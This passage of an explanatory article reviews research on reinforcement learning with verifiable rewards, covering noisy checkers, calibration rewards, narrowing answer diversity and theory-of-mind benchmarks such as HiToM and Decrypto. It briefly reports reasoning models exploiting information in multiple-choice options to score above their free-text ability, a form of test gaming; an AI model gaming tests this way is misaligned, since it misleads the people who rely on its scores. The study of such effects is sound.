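*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO mathematically and concludes that it does move a model towards this optimum. The paper studies checkers that make mistakes, such as incomplete tests for code. In its model, the outcome depends on *J*, the probability that the checker accepts a good answer minus the probability that it accepts a bad one. If *J* is positive, the bad answers eventually die out and noise affects only how long that takes, but if *J* is negative, the bad answers take over. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on Python problems with artificial noise and found the predicted switch at *J* = 0.

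The random person in the friend example behaves like one of these noisy checkers. They accept A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, so *J* = 0.2. Starting from an even split between A and B, the model would move towards A at a fifth of the speed it would with a perfect checker, but it would still end up always answering A. The 40% who read the message differently have the same effect on GRPO training as marking errors.

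A different reward would preserve the 60%. Let the model state a probability *s* that a person will choose A, and penalise it by the squared error, known as the Brier score. The expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *p*)*s*² = (*s* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

which is smallest when *s* = *p*. Here, stating 0.6 costs 0.24 on average and stating 1 costs 0.40. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, who train models with such a penalty, prove that adding it to the ordinary reward for correctness leaves the best answer unchanged. The model should still choose the answer most likely to be right, and should state its true chance of being right.

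Always answering A is fine if the user wants a single best guess. A weather forecaster who must say "rain" or "no rain" should say "rain" whenever it is more likely than not. But a reward for matching the one correct answer does not encourage the model to add that two in five people would disagree, which the person who changed the plans might want to know before apologising.

### What the result assumes

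The derivation assumes that the model must pick A or B. If the model could also answer "it could be either" and the checker accepted that, the best strategy could change. The derivation also assumes that nothing in the question indicates who will choose B. If nearly all close friends of the sender chose B, and the prompt mentioned who was asking, the model could get more reward by answering differently for different people.

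The derivation also leaves out any penalty for changing the model. DeepSeek's description of GRPO includes one based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. With a penalty of strength λ, the best odds of A against B are the original odds multiplied by exp((2*p* − 1)/λ). DeepSeek set λ to 0.04, so a model that began at 50% would end at over 99%, even without the division by the standard deviation, which would push it further. A much stronger penalty of 0.5 would leave it at about 60%, but this would match people's views only by coincidence, since the result also depends on where the model started. Damani and colleagues used no KL penalty in their training.

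Under these assumptions, a model trained this way on contested questions should become overconfident about them, giving one reading far more consistently than people do. The training should not harm its answers to deducible questions. Everyone who follows the story of the ball knows that Ben will look in the basket, so *p* is close to 1, which makes the best policy and the proportional one nearly the same. A test that marks answers against the majority's reading could show an improvement on contested questions, from 60% to 100% in the example, while the model's answers became less like the spread of human ones.

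The derivation gives no reason to expect rumination or literal readings. If most people take "some boys play" to mean that not all of them do, rewarding a model for agreeing with people pushes it towards that reading.

### Does training on mathematics reach other questions?

Most RLVR uses mathematics and code, so the model may never receive a reward for interpreting a message from a friend. The reward could be at fault only if training on mathematics changed how the model answers other kinds of question.

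*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models. It compared each model's improvement in mathematics with its improvement on other reasoning tasks, such as coding and science questions, and on four tests labelled "non-reasoning". These tests cover answering questions about a passage during a conversation, following instructions, distinguishing fabricated statements from accurate ones, and common sense about time, such as how long things usually take.

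Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other domains. Training method was a better predictor of which models failed than model size or family. All nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning in the published breakdown got worse on the non-reasoning tests, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning improved. The sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, got slightly worse.

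Finished models differ in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, training several versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For the two SFT versions, a larger Qwen model wrote worked solutions, with thinking on for one version and off for the other, and the researchers kept only the solutions that reached the right answer. The reinforcement learning version was trained with GRPO using only the problems and their final answers. The scores below are percentages.

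| Version | Mathematics (average) | Non-reasoning (average) | Following instructions | Common sense about time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 45.7 | 69.2 | 67.7 |
| SFT, thinking on | 49.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 38.2 |
| SFT, thinking off | 32.3 | 29.0 | 41.4 | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 53.2 | 70.0 | 74.0 |

SFT caused the loss, not rewarding correct answers, which counts against blaming the reward for poor performance elsewhere. This finding also fits the results for the word "some" in Olmo 3, where literal readings became much more common after SFT on thinking traces but not after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

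One of the study's examples resembles the over-analysis that the CogFlow paper calls cognitive rumination. The researchers asked for an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting, then counted the tokens that each trained model ranked differently from the base model. They found 14 in the reinforcement learning model's response and 158 in an SFT model's, including many instances of "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively". This is a single example, but it suggests that a model could learn to over-analyze by imitating thousands of long mathematical traces, and then reproduce their hesitations in a resignation email.

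The comparison has weaknesses. The SFT versions were trained with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) fifty times that of the reinforcement learning version. This difference is normal for the two methods, but it means the versions differed in more than the source of the training signal. Some of the losses also look like formatting failures. On the test of telling fabricated statements from accurate ones, where guessing should get about half right, the SFT model trained on thinking traces scored 2.3%, probably because it wasn't giving its answers in the form the marking program expected.

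Later work also suggests that SFT does not always harm performance on other tasks. The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 adds experiments and identifies *on-policy* training as the key to transfer. In on-policy training, which includes GRPO, the model learns from text it has just generated itself. The benefits carried over to other tasks whether the signal came from rewards or from supervised learning, so the damage seems to come from imitating another model's text. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, from the same conference, found that performance outside the training subject can fall at first and then recover as SFT continues, so some reported failures come from stopping too early. Data quality and the strength of the base model also mattered. Huan and colleagues made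 only one and a half passes through their SFT data, which might have been too few for a recovery.

None of the tests in the study measures social judgment. The closest are the questions about a conversation and about how long things take, and neither kind requires the model to work out what somebody felt. The study is some evidence that rewarding correct mathematics doesn't cause general damage, but a model could pass all four tests and still misjudge the supervisor.

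### Fewer different answers

Reinforcement learning does seem to have a cost of another kind, which an average score can hide. Researchers measure it with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *c*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *c*)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 26% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, it would almost certainly have solved both before training, and now it can solve only the first.

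Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. The researchers conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to use reasoning it was already capable of, but doesn't teach it fundamentally new reasoning. Imitating a stronger model could add new ways of reasoning. So imitation may widen what a model can do, even though it did more damage in other areas in Huan and colleagues' comparison.

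GRPO can make a model stop producing a correct answer without ever penalising that answer. Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that if a model finds the answer once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight attempts will miss it 92% of the time. A group with no correct answers produces no update, so it does not reinforce the rare answer. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same weights and make the model's outputs more uniform, so the rare answer may disappear before it earns a reward.

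Critics dispute what the decline means. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute it to too much training on problems the model can already solve. In their experiment, success on a single attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight of its current attempts, it solved more problems on difficult tests than the base model did within 256 attempts. This is good evidence against the claim that RLVR can't teach anything new. It also suggests that developers could avoid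 much of the narrowing by stopping earlier or choosing problems differently. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) likewise treats shrinkage and expansion of the range of problems a model can solve as two stages of one process.

For social questions, the variety of a model's answers matters more than whether one of them is correct. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) measured this variety directly in mathematics by sampling 256 responses to each question and grouping those with the same final answer. After RLVR, two small Qwen models gave fewer distinct answers at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never got right. On hard questions, they often settled on a wrong answer. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning traces also become more alike in wording, logic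 and meaning, and that wording becomes more uniform even across different questions.

If this carried over to the supervisor example, a trained model might mention annoyance or pressure every time and never suggest that the employee's job was about to be cut, even though its base model occasionally would. None of these studies tested such a case.

In mathematics, rewarding correctness doesn't strictly require this narrowing, because a model that alternated between two correct solutions would also earn the full reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in stating that, unless training also encourages variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. But Rad and colleagues' analysis shows that GRPO still tends to end up with one solution, because whichever correct solution starts out most probable gets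 reinforced most often and eventually crowds out the others. On the contested message, the reward itself favours a single answer, because A earns more than B on average.

As a model's answers become more uniform, its confidence also rises. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, its average confidence on a set of competition problems, measured by the probability it gave to its own responses, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model also became more accurate, but not enough to match its increased confidence, and a measure of how far its confidence exceeded its accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

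Damani and colleagues tested whether the overconfidence spreads beyond the subject of training. They trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights to answer factual questions from a set of paragraphs, some of which had the necessary evidence removed, and asked it how confident it was in each answer. On that task, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy shrank from 0.53 to 0.37, mainly because it got many more answers right. On six other sets of questions, including mathematics, science and common sense, its accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but it became more confident, and the gap grew from 0.40 to 0.46.

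## Does longer thinking make models worse at tests of mental states?

Training on mathematics might not help a model answer questions about people, even if it leaves the model's other abilities intact. Gong and colleagues tested this on nine models. The five reasoning models did worse in eight of fifteen comparisons, and on the hardest test, more thinking was associated with lower scores. However, a limit on response length may have caused much of this, and recent models answer far more of the hardest questions correctly when they are allowed to think at length.

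### Nine models and three tests

The three tests contain different kinds of question. HiToM's questions are about stories in which people move objects. In one, five people are in a bathroom with a green pepper in a blue suitcase. Sophia moves the pepper to a blue bottle and leaves. Jacob leaves without touching it. Lily moves it to a green pantry and leaves, then Lucas leaves, and Alexander puts it back in the suitcase. The easiest questions are about where the pepper really is. A fourth-order question might be "Where does Alexander think Lucas thinks Lily thinks Jacob thinks the pepper is?" The answer is the bottle, because Jacob left before Lily moved the pepper and the other three saw him go. Each question has 15 options (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*), so a guess is right about 7% of the time.

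In one of ToMATO's conversations, Ethan says he has just been busy, and his friend Liam replies that he can tell something is wrong. The model has to choose how Liam feels from options that include frustration at Ethan's secrecy and anxiety about raising a sensitive topic. In a short ToMBench scene, a manager looks through an employee's annual review and then nods as the employee walks past. According to the answer key, the manager wants to tell the employee the evaluation is high, although another option is that the manager is just saying hello.

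HiToM's questions are therefore largely deducible. The question about Liam is a favoured-reading question, and the one about the nod is close to underdetermined.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the non-reasoning model or mode and then for the reasoning one.

| Comparison | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
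| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

In every comparison, the reasoning models scored higher on ToMBench and lower on ToMATO, though o3 was only half a point behind on ToMATO. On HiToM, they scored lower in three of the five comparisons. Only the Qwen3 rows compare two modes of the same model.

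Whether thinking helped did not depend simply on whether a question was about facts or feelings. On ToMBench, Qwen3-8B gained most on questions about beliefs, where thinking raised its score from 65.6% to 83.3%, but scores on questions about emotions also rose in all five comparisons. On ToMATO, Qwen3-8B's biggest losses were on second-order questions. Thinking barely changed its score on what a character believes but lowered its score on what one character thinks the other believes from 59.5% to 49.3%. The gap was larger on HiToM's fourth-order questions, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 19.6% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.8%, although DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.8% on questions about an object's real location.

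### Longer traces and lower scores

Gong and colleagues looked for an explanation in the length of the responses. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, mostly on the higher-order questions, while its correct answers tended to be shorter. A hard question can cause both a long response and a wrong answer, so this pattern doesn't show that length causes errors. To test that, they varied the amount of thinking directly.

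OpenAI's reasoning models have a setting for how much effort to spend. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest setting and 69.3% at the highest. The setting made little difference on the other two tests.

With the open models, the researchers directly limited how long the models could think. When a trace reached the limit, they inserted the marker that closes the thinking block, which forced the model to answer. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on HiToM, compared with 48.1% with ordinary thinking and 55.8% with none. On ToMATO, a limit of 1,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's score from 71.4% to 72.8%, slightly below the 73.2% it got without thinking.

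A moderate amount of thinking also helped models that normally do none. On HiToM, prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B's score with thinking off from 52.5% to 64.7%.

These two pairs of scores average 69.4% and 58.6%, exactly what the two models scored in the main comparison. This is probably because HiToM contains every question twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once without (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Belief Nesting*). If so, the "non-reasoning" models reasoned step by step on half of the HiToM questions. Compared with its score on the plain prompts alone, Qwen3-32B gained about 15 points from thinking, rather than 9.

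You and colleagues also found that the answer key gives different answers to the two copies of the same question for 138 of HiToM's 600 distinct questions, including 55 of the 120 fourth-order ones. A model that always answers the same question the same way can therefore score at most 88.5%, not far above o3's score at its lowest effort. Both members of each pair compared were scored with the same faulty key, so it probably hid differences between them more than it created them.

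Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged thinking makes models worse at complex questions about mental states. They argue that further thinking accumulates evidence in mathematics because a model can check its intermediate steps. It usually can't check them in a social story, so further thinking adds noise and may replace a correct first impression.

They also suggest that thinking and not thinking have complementary strengths. Both modes of Qwen3-32B were right on 58 of the 240 fourth-order questions, counting both copies. Only the thinking mode was right on another 49, and only the non-thinking mode on another 39. A system that chose the right mode for each question would do better than either. But if the two modes' successes were unrelated, both would still be right on about 43 questions, so luck may account for much of the difference between them.

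### Hiding the answer options

Gong and colleagues noticed that in some traces the model went through the answer options looking for a reason to choose one, instead of following the story to its conclusion. They call this an "option matching shortcut". When they removed the options from HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's score with thinking on rose from 48.1% to 62.9%. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. For the reasoning models, the options seem to have been more of a distraction than a shortcut, because removing an easier route to the right answer should have lowered their scores.

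In other subjects, answer options tend to help reasoning models. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 sets of questions, including mathematics, science and economics. Large models that could reason after seeing the options scored well above their free-text results on the same questions, because they could exploit information in the options. When a model had to finish reasoning before it saw the options, its score was a much better predictor of its free-text performance.

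Gong and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that social and formal reasoning differ in kind, but the tests also differ in format. Most of the questions that Raman and colleagues used had four options, and a model that examines 15 options one by one writes a much longer trace.

Gong and colleagues developed two remedies. The first, Slow-to-Fast, counts how many times the model writes "wait", which often signals another round of checking. When the model is about to write it a third time, the program inserts a sentence telling it to answer. On HiToM, this raised the score of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, from 57.1% to 70.1%, but barely changed Qwen3-32B's. On ToMATO, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 64.8% to 70.0%, almost as high as its score without thinking, while the other four models' scores changed by 1.5 points or less. It made no useful difference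 on ToMBench, where one small model's score fell from 65.5% to 62.6%. Gong and colleagues suggest that on easier tests the interruption does about as much harm as good.

The second remedy, Think-to-Match, also hides the options until the model has finished thinking or is about to write its third "wait". It improved scores on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench. In one ToMBench question, a girl named Xiao Hong smiles at her friend Xiao Fang while they watch other children play, and the model has to choose the reason. Without the options, the model guessed that the smile might mean they agreed to go to the park. None of the options mentioned the park, but they included remembering a joke about another child and suggesting that the two make new friends.

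Hiding the options works on HiToM because the story names every possible location. A question about a motive has many reasonable answers. The options narrow these to the few that the test's designers had in mind, but the employee with the cold supervisor has no such list.

### What the token limit could explain

A token of English text averages four or five characters, so the study's limit of 2,048 tokens is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the same range where DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated. Gong and colleagues do not say in the main text or the appendix how they scored responses that reached the limit before giving an answer. Normally a response without an answer counts as wrong.

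The same limit makes thinking look harmful in mathematics. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 500 competition problems to Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Gong and colleagues used. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model solved 68.4% without thinking and 54.8% with thinking. When the researchers doubled the limit, it solved 71.0% with thinking.

Nie and colleagues break down a thinking model's accuracy as

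accuracy = *F* × *a* + (1 − *F*) × *b*

where *F* is the share of responses that finish within the limit, *a* is the accuracy of those responses and *b* is the accuracy of the rest. On easier school problems with a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% of Qwen3-8B's thinking responses finished, and 99.0% of these were correct. For the unfinished ones, a program searched the text for a likely answer and found the right one 31.8% of the time. Together these give an accuracy of 56.9%, against 93.1% with thinking off. The model could solve the problems by thinking, but it usually ran out of space.

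*When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports a similar result on a wider range of tests. In three of six tests, Qwen3 models often did worse with thinking turned on, mostly because they reached the token limit without answering.

These results don't justify concluding that thinking makes Qwen3-8B bad at mathematics. Gong and colleagues compare their own results on mental states with other researchers' results on mathematics and coding, and they did not test mathematics under their own limit. Their study therefore can't establish that extra thinking helps formal reasoning but harms social reasoning.

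Several of their findings fit the idea that unfinished responses lowered the scores:

- Closing the thinking block at 1,500 tokens leaves the model enough space to answer.
- Qwen3-32B did best on HiToM with a thinking limit of 2,000 tokens, which hardly shortens a 2,048-token response but does leave room for an answer.
- For Qwen3-8B on HiToM, this simple limit worked much better than Slow-to-Fast (70.6% against 55.7%). A long trace with fewer than three "waits" could still run out of space under Slow-to-Fast.
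- If the overall limit included o3's hidden reasoning, higher effort would have produced more unfinished responses.

Unfinished responses probably don't explain the whole effect. Qwen3-32B did better on HiToM with thinking than without it, even under the token limit. On ToMATO, the same model still gained nothing from thinking when the researchers forced it to answer in time, so thinking seems useless on that test rather than harmful. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, may also have played a part. Gong and colleagues set it to 0 wherever they could, while Raman and colleagues used the 0.6 to 0.8 recommended for reasoning models. Rerunning the three tests with a much higher token limit would show how much of the effect remains.

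Even if longer thinking lowers scores on HiToM, that is weak evidence about how models handle ambiguity, because most of the answers can be deduced from the story. A model that gets the pepper question wrong has failed to follow the story, and training in logical reasoning should make that mistake less common. The reasoning models scored a few points lower on one of the two tests that leave more to interpretation and a few points higher on the other.

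### A word game with an eavesdropper

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) also found that older models did better than reasoning models on some tasks, this time in a word game. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". On each turn Alice draws a three-digit code, such as 2-3-4, and gives a hint for the keyword each digit refers to, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob has to work out the code from the hints. Eve, who doesn't know the keywords, tries to work it out too, using the hints and codes from earlier turns. Alice therefore needs hints that are clear to Bob but obscure to Eve.

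The researchers built three theory-of-mind tests into the game. For the first two, they asked a model playing Eve to guess the keywords. In separate prompts, they then revealed the keywords and asked what Eve had thought they were beforehand, or what a second eavesdropper would think they were. In the weak version, a model passed if it gave any answer other than the real keywords. Most models did well, and Llama 3.1-70B, an older non-reasoning model, did slightly better than o1 and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking. In the strong version, a model had to repeat its original guess, and none did so more than 10% of the time.

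For the third test, a model playing Alice had to predict Eve's guess. On nearly every turn, every model except Llama predicted that Eve would find the code, even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only pick one of 24 possible codes. Eve actually succeeded about 52% of the time. Reminding the models that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. Llama still scored lower at predicting Eve's exact guess, but a model that always predicts success will be right about half the time without considering Eve's position.

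In the game itself, reasoning models were among the strongest players. Lupu and colleagues replayed ten games by pairs of people, with models taking over one role at a time. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 intercepted the most codes as Eve. Claude 3.7 also made the fewest mistakes of any model as Bob, but it still won far fewer games than the human players.

Lupu and colleagues conclude that newer reasoning models are significantly worse than older models at some theory-of-mind tasks. The scores do show this, but Llama 3.1-70B, an older model, comes from a different company than o1 or Claude 3.7, so reasoning training may not be the cause.

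### When longer thinking hurts in other subjects

Longer thinking can also lower accuracy on problems that don't involve people. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no thinking, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% with longer thinking when the prompt contained irrelevant probabilities. The models' reasoning sometimes included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

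The researchers varied length in two ways. In one, they asked for more or less thinking. In the other, they set no length, collected five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The second method compares responses to the same question, so it controls for differences in difficulty between questions. The clustering of DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM may reflect those differences. But even with the second method, a response may still be long because the model's reasoning went wrong.

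On logic puzzles, in which each clue rules out some possibilities, the results depended on the method. Longer responses were less accurate under the second method, but when the researchers asked for more thinking, most models showed no clear trend and some improved. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models thought. The drop in accuracy therefore depends on the problem, and it can occur in pure deduction.

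Researchers can track how a model's answer changes during a reasoning trace by stopping the trace at various points and asking for an answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach a correct answer early and then abandon it for a wrong one. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found that, on average, each of six models was between 5.6 and 13.4 percentage points less accurate at the end of its thinking than at its peak. The drop was 1.8 points on a mathematics test and 17.0 on a test of graduate-level science. These figures probably exaggerate the harm, because the peak is the highest of several noisy measurements and so tends to be too high.

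The result most relevant to ambiguity comes from *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), which compares questions that have an answer with questions that the available information leaves undetermined. When asked to answer directly, models recognised 77.1% of the undetermined questions as having no definite answer. Prompts asking for progressively longer reasoning reduced this to 66.5% and then 62.1%. Accuracy on the questions with an answer fell by only 1.7 points, which the study treats as noise.

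Most of the drop came with the first request for reasoning, so whether a model reasons seems to matter more than how long it reasons. The experiment varied the prompt, not the training, so it can't show what logical training does. But it does suggest that asking a model to reason makes it more likely to settle on an answer when the information given doesn't determine one.

### Newer models with more room to think

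Ordinary false-belief tasks are now too easy to show whether thinking helps. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 answered one such task almost perfectly at low, medium and high effort. *OmniToM* (2026) includes a check in which models labelled characters' beliefs in 21 stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 92.9% correctly with thinking and 93.0% without it, and raising GPT-5's effort from low to medium added only half a point.

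You and colleagues wrote harder questions, in which each level of belief depends on a different event in the story. Only three of HiToM's 120 fourth-order questions meet that standard. They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the researchers did not request extended thinking, the four models averaged 20.0% on fourth-order questions and 21.9% on fifth-order ones. With thinking enabled, they averaged 60.5% and 57.9%. Some of the models may have reasoned a little without being asked, in which case the full benefit of thinking is probably larger. The questions are also hard for people. Twenty volunteers, who could not reread the stories, got 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right.

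Even with thinking, the models evidently made errors when combining facts they could extract from the story. Their averages rose to 83.2% and 85.8% when they only had to record who had seen or heard what, and an ordinary program worked out the nested beliefs from those records.

The effect of answer options also varies by model. Without extended thinking, adding seven options to the stories' questions raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 34.0% to 92.4% but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 36.2% to 30.0%. GPT-6 Sol's score hardly changed. These differences make the HiToM result weaker evidence of how options affect social reasoning in general.

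A token limit can still hide some of the benefit of thinking. *Sanzaru* (2026) describes a cooperative game about a bomb, in which the players have different information and limited ways to communicate. Teams using Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of games with thinking off, 30.6% with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking and 59.7% with no limit. With the 4,096-token limit, fewer teams ran out of time than with thinking off, but slightly more took a wrong action (109 of 216 games, up from 97). A researcher who tested only up to that limit would have concluded that thinking made the teams quicker to act but no better at choosing what to do.

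## Where does explicit reasoning help with social questions?

Recent models answer far more of the hardest questions about nested beliefs correctly when they reason before answering, provided their output limit is high enough. Reasoning might give a model an ability it otherwise lacks, or it might make the model use an existing ability more reliably. The studies that favour explicit reasoning offer some evidence about which explanation is right, and they also suggest that some kinds of social question benefit much more than others.

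### Small changes to familiar stories

In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed theory-of-mind tests designed for children. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics replied that these tests and their answers were common in the training data. Tomer Ullman found that GPT-3 failed the tests when he changed the stories in ways a person would consider trivial.

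*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested whether reasoning models still fail in this way, using GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with thinking on and off. The models are more than a year old, since an earlier version of the work, de Haan's bachelor thesis *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks*, dates from August 2025.

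The models scored almost the same on standard tests. Grok-3-mini made the only mistake on the false-belief stories, when it merged what two characters knew. In another test, Strange Stories, models explain why a character said or did something. The stories cover lies, pretence, jokes, white lies, misunderstandings, sarcasm and double bluffs. Every model got full marks on the first five types, and Claude did equally well overall with thinking on or off. On true-or-false questions about a longer story with several layers of belief, Claude scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

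Thinking made a bigger difference when the researchers altered the stories. They wrote 14 new prompts based on Ullman's changes, because newer models might have seen the originals in training. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had packed the box himself.

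An answer earned full marks if it and its reasoning were correct, and half marks if the reasoning came close or the model corrected itself when questioned. Claude earned 10 marks out of 14 with thinking and 7 without. The whole difference came from six prompts that earned half marks without thinking and full marks with it. Thinking never turned a complete failure into a success. De Haan and colleagues therefore argue that the model could already solve these problems but that odd wording easily confused it, and that reasoning made it more consistent.

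They credit RLVR with this improvement, but the comparison doesn't justify that claim because, as they acknowledge, Claude without thinking is not the same as its base model. Fourteen prompts is also a very small sample.

Every model failed the remaining four prompts, except that GPT-5 got half marks on two. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain view. Claude, with thinking on, called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the problem is hard for a model that can't picture the scene. But Claude may have recognised a familiar story and given the usual answer.

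### Can anyone tell steadier from more capable?

An average score doesn't show whether a model answers inconsistently or always fails the same questions. A model that scores 60% on a test might have a 60% chance of success on every question, or it might always get the same 60% of the questions right and the rest wrong. Steadier reasoning could raise the score to 100% in the first case but wouldn't help in the second. A researcher has to ask each question many times, in different words, to find out which case applies.

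De Haan and colleagues propose a similar comparison between a reasoning model and its own base model using pass@*k*, which allows several attempts at each question. If the base model could solve everything the reasoning model did, given enough attempts, then training would have made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve new questions.

This works better in mathematics than on multiple-choice tests. On HiToM, where each question has 15 options, random guessing would have a 98.8% chance of picking the right one at least once in 64 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researcher would need to remove the options or mark the reasoning as well as the answer. The result would also depend on how many attempts the researcher allows. A base model that finds the answer once in a million attempts has the ability, but not in any practically useful sense.

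Another approach is to examine the model's internals. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) did this for arithmetic and concluded that RLVR improved performance by changing the distribution of final outputs rather than the model's internal representations of reasoning errors. Repeating the experiment on belief stories would test the steadiness hypothesis more directly than comparing scores.

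### Keeping several hypotheses alive

Instead of relying on a model's own style of reasoning, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, prescribed the steps. Their method, thought-tracing, resembles the calculation about the cold supervisor, except that a language model supplies the hypotheses and judges the likelihoods. It has six steps:

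1. The model goes through the story from one character's position. It labels each sentence as an action by that character or a fact about the situation, and infers which facts the character perceived.
2. It writes four hypotheses about what the character thinks or wants. Each starts with a weight of one quarter.
3. As the story continues, the model revises each hypothesis to take in what the character has now seen.
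4. When the character acts, the model judges how likely that action would be under each hypothesis. It chooses from six levels, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)", and the program converts the choices into weights that add up to 1.
5. If too few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program draws four new ones from the old set in proportion to their weights. Strong hypotheses get duplicated and weak ones tend to disappear. If all four have become too similar, the model paraphrases them.
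6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until the story ends. The model then summarises the weighted hypotheses at each point, and the program inserts the summaries into the story.

Suppose David opens a fridge, sees an apple, closes the door and tries a cupboard. The four hypotheses are that he wants the apple, a plate, a glass or a book. If the model rates the likelihood of his behaviour at 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 under these hypotheses, their weights become 0.04, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.21. Resampling would probably drop the apple hypothesis.

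The method simplifies Bayesian inference by replacing the old weight with the new one, instead of multiplying the running product by each new likelihood as in the supervisor example. Earlier evidence is carried forward only through resampling and whatever the model retains of the story when it evaluates the next action.

The model can also judge the likelihoods badly. When Kim and colleagues examined the errors, they often found that a character kept coming across an object and leaving it there, yet the model hypothesised that the character was searching for that object. People would conclude that it was not the goal. In the example, this would be like giving the apple a likelihood of 0.9, and the program would then carry the mistake forward.

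### Results on four tests

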